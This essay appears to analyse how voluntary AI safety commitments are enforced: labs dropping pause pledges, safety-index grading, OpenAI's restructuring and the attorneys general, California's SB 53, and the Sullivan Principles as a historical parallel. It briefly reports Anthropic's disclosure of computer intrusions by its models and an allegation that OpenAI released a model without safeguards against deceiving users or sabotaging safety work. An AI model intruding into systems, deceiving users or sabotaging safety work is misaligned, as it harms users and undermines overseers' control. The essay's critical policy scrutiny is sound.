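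Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the pledge. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and said it would maintain them whatever its rivals did. It turned many of the stronger safeguards planned for later into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals. It describes these goals as public but not as hard commitments.

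Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, since a RAND report calls the strongest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

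OpenAI had made its change ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is a milder retreat than Anthropic's, and the Index's evidence lists halting development among the safeguards OpenAI requires at its highest level of danger.

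Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, said the company would pause development or deployment, or add other protections, if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards. One of the Index's reviewers judged that later versions had effectively voided this commitment. The company's stated reasoning resembles Anthropic's. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the company's researchers said, in an earlier revision of the framework, that security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them.

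Meta said in its 2025 framework that it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk. It published a new framework in April 2026, and a reviewer found that Meta, too, had weakened its commitment to pause development. Meta's reason is unclear.

The reviewers called all this "moving goalpost" and warned of a race to the bottom. They asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the changes, and the report argues that a promise to pause should hold whatever competitors do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, saying the companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates OpenAI's position, given its conditions, but is closer to the truth about Anthropic, which could now publish a report concluding that the risk was unacceptably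 high for the industry as a whole and still release the model.

One reviewer blamed Anthropic in particular, saying its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates don't really support this. OpenAI's exception came ten months before Anthropic's new policy, and Google DeepMind was already making the industry-wide argument in 2025. Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. Meta's new framework did follow Anthropic's by six weeks, but nothing shows that Meta used the change that way.

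Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, it could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or admitted that it wouldn't pause and offered more information instead. They prefer the last option. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards.

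The argument is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but a weaker defence of the value of such promises in general. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would be a serious setback for the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because that situation was getting closer. It probably didn't break the promise in the strict sense, since it acted before reaching the higher levels and had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But people who trusted the company because of the pledge can no longer rely on it.

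The new conditions also make the promises harder for outsiders to check. To show that OpenAI had wrongly relaxed a safeguard, a critic would need to know what OpenAI did and whether a rival's safeguards were weaker, and both companies keep most of that information private. A company that relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival may also give the next company grounds to do the same.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option of a slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Index, every such offer depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms everyone can verify. No company has promised to stop first. The offers also don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it had begun, so for now no company could break them.

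### Why the grades hardly moved

The grades barely reflect the reviewers' anger. Of the four companies they criticised, Anthropic and Meta got higher grades for their safety frameworks than in the winter edition, OpenAI got the same grade, and Google DeepMind got a lower one. Anthropic's overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66, even though the company dropped its best-known promise between the two editions.

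Timing is part of the explanation, since OpenAI had already made its change before the winter edition. The new frameworks also contain improvements. The reviewers praised Anthropic's for its detail and its provisions on outside review, and they might have graded it higher without the retreat on pausing. But the four indicators in this domain cover how a company identifies, measures and treats risks and governs that process, not whether it still stands by what it promised last year. The reviewers could take that into account, although their form was about the current document.

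Averaging dilutes any penalty the reviewers impose. Suppose a company scores 3.0, a B, in all six domains. It abandons a major pledge, and the panel cuts its score for safety frameworks to 2.0. Its overall score falls only to 2.83. If it also explains the decision so openly that its score for information sharing rises to 4.0, its overall score returns to 3.0, and the overall grade no longer reflects the abandoned pledge.

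The scoring of the White House commitments has the same problem. A percentage fairly summarises how many things a company has done, but it can obscure a failure on one promise that matters more than the others. Securing model weights accounts for three of the 30 questions, so a company could fail all three and still score 90 per cent. Meta failed all three and still scored 67 per cent, which put it joint fifth with Amazon.

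A grader could avoid this by publishing a separate list of each company's promises, with the original wording, date and status (kept, changed, withdrawn or broken) of each. Anthropic's pause pledge would then appear as "withdrawn, February 2026" regardless of the company's average score.

### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are better suited to public scorecards because one of them has a deadline. The signers promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone can check whether a company has published one.

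METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts sixteen original signers and four later ones. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, ten of them original signers. The other six original signers, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), are missing from METR's list, though a company could argue that another of its documents should count. The Index also found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

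Mistral had promised to publish a framework and had not done so, which is about as clear as a broken voluntary commitment gets. Oddly, the Index's reviewers still gave companies without a framework a little credit for having signed relevant commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, runs a tracker for the Seoul commitments. Its most useful finding concerned xAI, which published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would have a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed this deadline. xAI published its framework that August.

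The attention may have helped prompt xAI to publish its late framework, although the company could simply have been slow. The Midas Project needed no inside access or expert panel to track the pledge, because xAI had named a document and a date. Such trackers are much less able to check the rest of the Seoul commitments. Anyone can confirm that a framework exists, but an outsider can't check whether a company keeps its promise to hold back a model whose risks stay too high. Trackers can also draw attention away from the quality of a framework, because a company that publishes a weak one on time looks better than one that publishes a strong one late.

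### What inside access adds

An invited reviewer can examine things that no scorecard covers. In July 2026, after the Index had stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic disclosed three computer intrusions by its models. The panel for a later edition would still have to rely largely on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic planned to bring in METR for an independent review. If the company supplied its records, METR could check when staff noticed the intrusions, whether the monitoring worked and whether the safeguards Anthropic had promised were switched on.

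An outside evaluator that relies on a company for access gives up some independence. Anthropic picked METR, and an arrangement between them would have to settle what METR sees and publishes. The Index's reviewers found similar limits in outside testing before release. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer their testers payment, and other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish freely. Access can also come too late. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

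Anthropic's policy provides another way to get evidence from inside the company. It says Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to review whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report went to the right people on time without deciding whether the model was safe. Even this limited check is quite close to what holding a company to its word requires. Williams and Freund are more worried about the content of the Risk Reports, where Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

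Scorecards and inside reviews would work better together. A grader the company hasn't invited in can't read Anthropic's logs, but it can lower the company's score if the annual review is late or isn't published. The Institute has made a start by asking companies in its 2026 survey about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators.

### When a bad grade changes conduct

The best evidence on this comes from pollution. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), the business scholars Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred firms that an American agency had rated on their environmental record for the benefit of ethical investors. The agency had greatly expanded its coverage, which let them compare newly rated firms with others. Firms that received a poor rating went on to improve their environmental performance more than the rest. The effect was stronger in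 heavily regulated industries and among firms that had cheap ways to improve. (Chatterji later became OpenAI's chief economist.)

If AI companies behave similarly, a bad grade should get them to do things that take little effort, such as publishing a policy or filling in a survey. There are some signs of this. In the summer of 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had done the same by 2026, although whistleblower campaigners had also been asking for this. Max Tegmark, who leads the Institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he is not a neutral source. The number of companies answering the survey has stayed at five since the winter, though it was lower in the early editions.

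A company that pauses a frontier model, by contrast, could lose its lead, and no plausible change in its grade would make up for that. Chatterji and Toffel's results give little reason to expect that a scorecard alone could enforce a promise to pause.

Their study also had two advantages that AI graders lack. American law requires many firms to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers could check whether conduct had improved without relying on the rating itself. When an AI company's grade rises, there is usually no separate way to tell whether its models became safer or it just published longer documents. The environmental ratings also had an obvious audience in investors, who might sell their shares, while it is less clear who would act on an AI company's low grade.

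Campaigners and investors could both use scorecards to put pressure on AI companies. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index of how technology and telecommunications companies treat their users' rights. Interviews with companies and civil society groups suggested that the index helped social movements by giving them clear, newsworthy information. Among investors, the American bishops have promised to avoid investing in AI companies that fail to safeguard human dignity, but have not said how they will judge this. If they adopted a published test, such as whether a company has kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework, a company that failed it might lose them as a shareholder.

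### The graders' own interests

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to regulate AI much more strictly. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for this in February 2026, and it also uses the Index to make the case. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the winter results with a complaint from Tegmark that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". Good grades across the Index would weaken the Institute's argument that self-regulation has failed.

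The reviewers aren't the Institute's employees, and the Institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But several are campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation, and Russell has warned about the loss of human control for years. Axios points out that several panelists share the Institute's worries. This doesn't disqualify them, since people who study a danger often come to worry about it, but it does mean that the grades reflect a view about which risks matter.

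Two of the 37 indicators are hard to defend. One records whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the Institute's own October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can reasonably oppose such a ban and still keep every promise it has made. The two indicators probably have little effect on the results. Both belong to a domain of ten indicators, and if the reviewers weighed those ten equally, the two would make up about 3 per cent of the overall score. Removing them would still be wise, because they give a company with a bad grade an easy way to dismiss the rest of the scorecard.

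There is some evidence that the panel doesn't simply follow the Institute's politics. It gave Anthropic a better grade for its safety framework just after the company dropped a pledge that the Institute badly wanted it to keep.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is also a risk. The objection has some merit, since many of the indicators assume that a developer controls how people use its model. Mistral's leaders also play down the extreme risks to which the Index devotes a whole domain, but the company would have come last even without that domain. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, which don't exempt open models from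 the promise to publish a safety framework.

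## OpenAI's nonprofit mission and the attorneys general

When Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, no official had the power to act. State attorneys general can, however, go to court to enforce OpenAI's oldest promise, because its founders set it up as a charity in 2015 and wrote the promise into its legal purpose. Campaigners who thought OpenAI was breaking that promise therefore had to persuade one of two attorneys general to act, rather than stop the company themselves.

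### A promise that officials could enforce

OpenAI's founders promised in its founding certificate that its technology would benefit the public, and they "irrevocably dedicated" its property to that purpose, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). OpenAI now describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. No law required the founders to set up OpenAI as a charity, so this began as a voluntary commitment. Once they had done so and accepted donations, they could no longer treat its assets as their own.

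OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". OpenAI has its headquarters in California, whose attorney general supervises charitable assets there. No official had a comparable role in enforcing the voluntary commitments that AI developers made to the White House.

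OpenAI's legal mission did not guarantee that its board could uphold it. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, with capped returns for investors, under the nonprofit board's control. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted him to be candid. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) recounts that pressure from Microsoft and employees brought him back within five days, and a new board took over.

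### The plan to remove nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may weigh a stated public benefit against profit. The nonprofit would give up control and focus on making grants. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) argued that this reversed the existing structure and that OpenAI probably did not meet the legal conditions for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. OpenAI said it needed ordinary shares to attract investors and staff.

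Two groups of critics with different aims organised against the plan. One was a coalition of Californian charities, foundations and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity and later called EyesOnOpenAI. In April 2025 more than fifty organisations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They modelled their request on California's treatment of nonprofit health providers in the 1990s, when the state made those that became for-profit companies fund independent foundations with the full value of their charitable assets. The coalition wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, value OpenAI's assets and have them transferred to charities that OpenAI did not control. In KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, one of the coalition's leaders said he did not oppose the conversion itself.

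The other group published an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), the same month. Its signers included former OpenAI employees, law professors, several Nobel laureates and Joan Neal of NETWORK, a Catholic social justice lobby. They wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge because they thought no price could make up for losing control of a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The coalition, by contrast, might have accepted a fair payment.

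OpenAI also consulted outsiders of its own choosing. Six days after the petition, it named the members, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta, of a commission on its charitable work. The commission asked many organisations, including the petitioners, how the nonprofit could help in fields such as health and education. The question was reasonable, but it did not address the petitioners' complaint, which was about who would control OpenAI and its assets.

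### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the business would still become a public benefit corporation. Ten days later, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told Bonta that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate nonprofit control. That was correct by then, but the petition had described the plan fairly when the coalition filed it. The lawyers also rejected the demands for a new valuation and a transfer of assets.

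Several of the open letter's signers replied in a second Not for Private Gain letter (2025) that "control" might mean much less than before. Under the old structure, the subsidiary had to put the mission ahead of profit, and the nonprofit managed it directly. An attorney general could therefore oversee the whole business by holding the nonprofit's board to its duties. Under the new structure, the nonprofit would elect directors who had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit could replace directors who put profit first, but their replacements would have the same duty. Only large shareholders could sue the company for neglecting its public benefit, and the signers knew of no reported case in which any had done so.

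They asked the attorneys general to require a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that put the mission above everything else. They also wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit or some other independent means of enforcement.

### What the critics got

Both offices agreed in October 2025 not to oppose a revised restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed her conditions in a press release, and the California Department of Justice signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The table compares the conditions with the critics' main demands.

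| Demand | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | Met: it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them |
| The mission comes before profit | Met for safety and security decisions only |
| A majority of directors are independent | Met, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI and help it | Partly met: the company must publish and use the charter that contains the promise |
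| Investors' profits stay capped | Not met |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not among the conditions, though the nonprofit gets access to the company's technology |
| An independent valuation of the charity's assets | Disputed: Delaware hired a financial adviser, but the coalition still wants a valuation |
| Assets go to independent charities | Not met: the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 per cent of the company |

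The strongest condition concerns the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and must receive the information directors regularly get. Neither Axon's ethics board nor DeepMind Health's reviewers had anything close to this power.

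But the committee belongs to a nonprofit most of whose directors also run the company. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two organisations were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". The conditions required at least two of the nonprofit's directors to be off the company's board within a year. This requirement is modest, but anyone with both boards' membership lists can check it.

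California can take disputes over the agreement to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement on its own. Senior people at the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to changes such as a new mission for the company or the loss of the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors. The agreement does not expressly allow Bonta to veto such changes, but he kept all his existing legal powers.

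The campaigners are not parties to the agreement and have no role in enforcing it. OpenAI must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to publish what the company tells Bonta's office at their meetings. Scholars interviewed for Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) thought the public should see why the two offices approved the restructuring.

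Attorneys general also have interests of their own. The California agreement opens with several statements about OpenAI's jobs, growth and tax payments in the state, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there. Keeping the company in the state may well benefit Californians, but it does little for the rest of humanity.

### Whether the campaign made the difference

OpenAI gave outsiders some of the credit for the reversal. In the announcement, which Lawfare quotes, it said it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two offices. The timing fits, since the reversal came less than four weeks after the petition. The coalition calls itself a driving force behind Bonta's investigation.

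This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "civic leaders" could include the commission OpenAI had just appointed, and a company might rather say that it listened to the community than that its regulators objected. Jennings' office attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general and didn't mention the campaigners.

The officials had also started early. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan. The coalition made its formal request to Bonta on 29 January 2025, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that Bonta was already investigating by the time of the April petition. Even Weissman, who doubted that OpenAI's nonprofit was independent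 at all, had told The Markup (2025) that the California attorney general's office was "a serious regulator of nonprofits".

OpenAI had other reasons to retreat. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing to stop the restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge indicated in March 2025 that she would be inclined to block it if his donations had created a charitable trust. OpenAI also told Bonta that its recent investors had made their funding conditional on a change of structure. It could hardly close such a deal while two attorneys general were threatening to challenge it, though it could have ignored a petition.

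So the officials would probably have protected the nonprofit's control without the campaign. The campaigners may have had more influence on the details. In its letter of 15 May, OpenAI said the company's directors would balance the mission against other interests. By October, the directors had to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. This is a narrower version of what the open letter's signers had asked for after the reversal, although the states' own lawyers could have thought of it too. The coalition's main demand, to move the assets to independent charities, failed. Outside pressure seems to have worked best where it gave the officials a better way to do what they already wanted to do.

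### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, before the restructuring was settled, OpenAI's lawyers used its legal fight with Musk to subpoena at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised OpenAI, including the San Francisco Foundation, The Midas Project and the youth-led group Encode. In May, OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta that the company planned to stay in dialogue with the petitioners.

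Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was supporting a California safety bill at the time, and Calvin believed OpenAI was using Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He said insurers then refused to cover the group.

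Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that several groups had begun campaigning against the restructuring after Musk sued. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Kwon said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon's explanation is partly reasonable for Encode. Encode (2024) had asked the court to let it file a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction, and a party can fairly ask who is paying for a brief against it. But OpenAI could have asked about money without asking for messages to legislators. The explanation is weaker for The Midas Project, which Johnston said had received nothing from Musk.

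Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena costs a group with a few staff far more, relative to its means, than sending one costs OpenAI. A company can therefore make criticism expensive even for watchdogs that need nothing from it. A group considering helping in a lawsuit now has to think about whether it can afford its own lawyer.

### Musk v. OpenAI and who may sue

Musk's lawsuit tested whether anyone besides an attorney general could enforce OpenAI's mission. He had donated about $38 million and alleged that OpenAI broke a charitable trust by becoming, in effect, a closed, profit-seeking business. OpenAI argued that he had no right to sue and, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*, accused him of trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general.

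Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Musk on that point in January 2026. She wrote in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) that California allows the attorney general, a trustee, a donor who created the trust or someone else with a "special interest" to enforce a charitable trust. Musk qualified as a donor. Members of the general public do not qualify, because California's courts wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

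Humanity is the beneficiary of OpenAI's promise, and on Darwall's account anyone may demand that OpenAI keep it. But most churches and campaign groups have given OpenAI no money, so they would need to show some special interest before they could ask a court to enforce the promise.

Musk had the right to sue, but on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the duties of nonprofits.

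Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public, since he owned a rival AI company. California Attorney General Bonta declined to join the lawsuit in April 2025, partly because Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to the Reuters report *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, carried by Fidelity.

But Musk got evidence that no petition had produced, because OpenAI had to hand over the private notes of its president, Greg Brockman. In November 2017, shortly after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to it. He added that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk is a rival of OpenAI, but that doesn't make the note less informative.

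The coalition tried to use the trial to get Bonta to revisit his agreement. Its letter, announced in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), also asked him to commission an independent valuation and check whether the nonprofit was really governing itself. One member alleged that OpenAI might have withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval. That would matter legally because he had agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had not left out any material facts.

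In July two coalition members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), reported in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that Bonta's office had responded to their public records request by confirming an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, and they didn't say what this one covered. They also asked the federal securities regulator to pause OpenAI's planned share sale, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully disclosed the risks in its governance. Investors may care more than the public about whether a court could make OpenAI give the Foundation more shares.

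### SB 53 and safety frameworks

California gave its attorney general a similar role over safety frameworks when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also bans materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework.

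A developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for it. Employees can sue if their company punishes them for reporting serious dangers. Churches, watchdogs and customers can only send their evidence to the attorney general. A court's finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the penalty, which is small compared with its 2025 revenue of more than $20 billion.

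SB 53 lets developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped the four leading developers from softening their pledges to pause. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so a critic must check whether a promise is in that document or only in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

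The law is also vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress can override them.

The Midas Project made an early attempt to use SB 53 in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

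OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, which it did not think this model could do. Calvin, who had read the same documents, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

Before SB 53, OpenAI would in practice have had the final say on what its own framework required. Now a judge could decide, but only if the attorney general brought a case. His office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

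## The Sullivan Principles in apartheid South Africa

SB 53 gives California's attorney general some power to hold AI developers to promises they wrote themselves. No official had such power over American companies in apartheid South Africa in the 1970s. No American law governed how they treated their black employees, and South African law often required them to discriminate. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, persuaded well over a hundred of them to sign a voluntary code, the Sullivan Principles, and to let a consultancy grade them on it every year. Ten years after launching the code, he concluded that it could not end apartheid and told the companies to leave.

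### From a shareholder vote to a code

General Motors invited Sullivan onto its board in late 1970, when campaigners were demanding that it appoint black directors. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman, 2003) recounts that an Episcopal bishop came to Sullivan's first meeting, in May 1971, with the first shareholder resolution asking a company to pull out of South Africa completely. Sullivan spoke in favour of the resolution and voted for it, against the rest of the board. It won 1.29 per cent of the vote, and the other directors snubbed him for months.

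He softened his position after a trip to South Africa in 1975. American managers and a few moderate black leaders urged him to ask the companies to provide the same working conditions there as at home. In January 1976 he invited the chairman of IBM, the chief executive of General Motors and 17 other executives to help him write a code. Twelve companies had signed it by the time he announced it on 1 March 1977, according to The Christian Century's review of Sethi and Williams's *Economic Imperatives and Ethical Values in Global Business* (2000), the main study of the scheme.

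Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte's *The Sullivan Principles* (1977), a German archive's copy of the text, lists six principles:

1. No racial segregation in eating, comfort and work facilities
2. Equal and fair employment practices
3. Equal pay for equal or comparable work
4. Training to prepare substantial numbers of non-white workers for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs
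5. More non-white workers in management and supervisory positions
6. Better lives for employees outside work, in areas such as housing, transport, schooling and health

None of the principles involved breaking South African law. The first version left out trade unions, apparently because several important companies refused to accept them. Even the first principle made some signers nervous. A month after the launch, Union Carbide wrote to Sullivan that it had taken down nearly all its "whites-only" signs but had left one on a women's toilet in Johannesburg, where it described its approach as still "feeling our way".

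Sullivan kept widening the code through what he called amplifications. In the first, in 1978, he asked companies to acknowledge black workers' right to form unions and to set their lowest wages well above the local minimum living level. In the fourth, in December 1984, he asked them to press the South African government to repeal the apartheid laws, which later texts list as a seventh principle. The companies negotiated over the wording and mostly disliked being drawn into politics, but the code got stricter each time. The leading AI developers, by contrast, have weakened their pledges to pause.

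### How the grading worked

In 1978 Sullivan hired Arthur D. Little, a Massachusetts consultancy, to assess the companies. The original plan was to keep each company's results private and publish one combined report. A combined report couldn't help universities and other large investors decide which shares to keep, so the firm began publishing a grade for every company.

The firm's Ninth Report (October 1985) explains the method in detail. It survives as an appendix to the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission's *State Investments with South African Investors* (1986).

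Each company first filled in a questionnaire, which in 1984 ran to 55 pages and more than a hundred questions, according to *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (Huber, 1984), a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation. The company's outside accountants then checked four figures: total payroll, total employment, how far the lowest wage exceeded the living level, and spending on education and community projects. They did not have to judge whether the canteen was really desegregated.

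Arthur D. Little next applied nine pass-or-fail requirements drawn from the first three principles. For example, a company's entry pay had to be at least 30 per cent above the living level, and it had to tell its employees its grade. A company that passed all nine could earn up to 60 points for educating people outside its workforce, training and promoting its own staff, and helping local communities. Arthur D. Little set the boundaries between grades after seeing how the scores were distributed. It published the grades but not the scores.

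In 1985, 112 companies reported on 146 separate businesses, with these results:

| Grade | Meaning | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| I | Making good progress | 36 |
| II | Making progress | 88 |
| III | Needs to become more active | 22 |

About 85 per cent passed. Of the 22 that failed, only four had missed a basic requirement, and the rest had scored too few points. Another 63 new signatories did not yet have to report.

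Fees from the signatory companies paid for the grading and for Sullivan's office. By 1985 each company owed between $1,200 and $8,400 a year, depending on its worldwide sales. A committee of the companies' executives, chaired by Sal Marzullo of Mobil, paid about $18,000 a month to Arthur D. Little, which Sullivan himself had chosen as the grader. Managers from the companies also helped revise the grading questionnaire.

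Sethi and Williams, business ethicists who worked closely with the scheme, thought the monitoring became its "Achilles heel". They blamed soft grading and weak oversight by Arthur D. Little. They wondered whether Sullivan put up with this because he did not see what weak auditing would lead to, or because he thought he could get better results by raising the standard from the pulpit.

The treatment of unions is probably the worst example. All 146 businesses passed the 1985 requirement on freedom of association, yet Seidman reports that many companies with consistently top grades had never recognised a union representing black workers. Hewlett-Packard argued that it should not have to recognise unions in South Africa because it recognised none anywhere else. Arthur D. Little's staff visited the country every year but never asked employees about their experience with unions. "The what?" was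 the most common answer when researchers asked black union activists about the Sullivan Principles in the mid-1980s.

### What a failing grade cost

Neither Sullivan nor Arthur D. Little could fine anyone. The grades mattered because investors used them.

After police fired on student demonstrators in Soweto in June 1976, American students began demanding that their universities sell shares in companies with South African operations. Harvard decided in 1977 to keep shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform, and many universities followed. They needed a way to identify these companies, and the principles Sullivan had just published gave them one. At the end of 1977, 78 companies were reporting on their progress.

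Connecticut passed the first state divestment law in 1982, and by the end of 1986 about twenty states had some form of divestment law or policy. Many required public funds to sell shares in companies that had not signed the Principles or had signed but failed to meet them. The cities of Philadelphia and Washington had passed their own divestment laws by 1984.

Refusing to take part became expensive. The head of Dun & Bradstreet in South Africa said that his company had integrated long before Sullivan wrote anything down, and that signing just because it was the easy way out would be "hypocrisy". In December 1985 the University of North Carolina at Greensboro ordered the sale of its Dun & Bradstreet shares because the company had not signed. Loctite, which makes fasteners, called the compulsory fee "low-grade blackmail" and was one of 30 companies that dropped off the list in 1983. By October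 1985 it was back, one of 16 that returned that year. Another 45 American companies joined for the first time, and the number of American signatories rose from 128 to 178. (Seidman gives 112 for 1985, which is the number that filed reports.)

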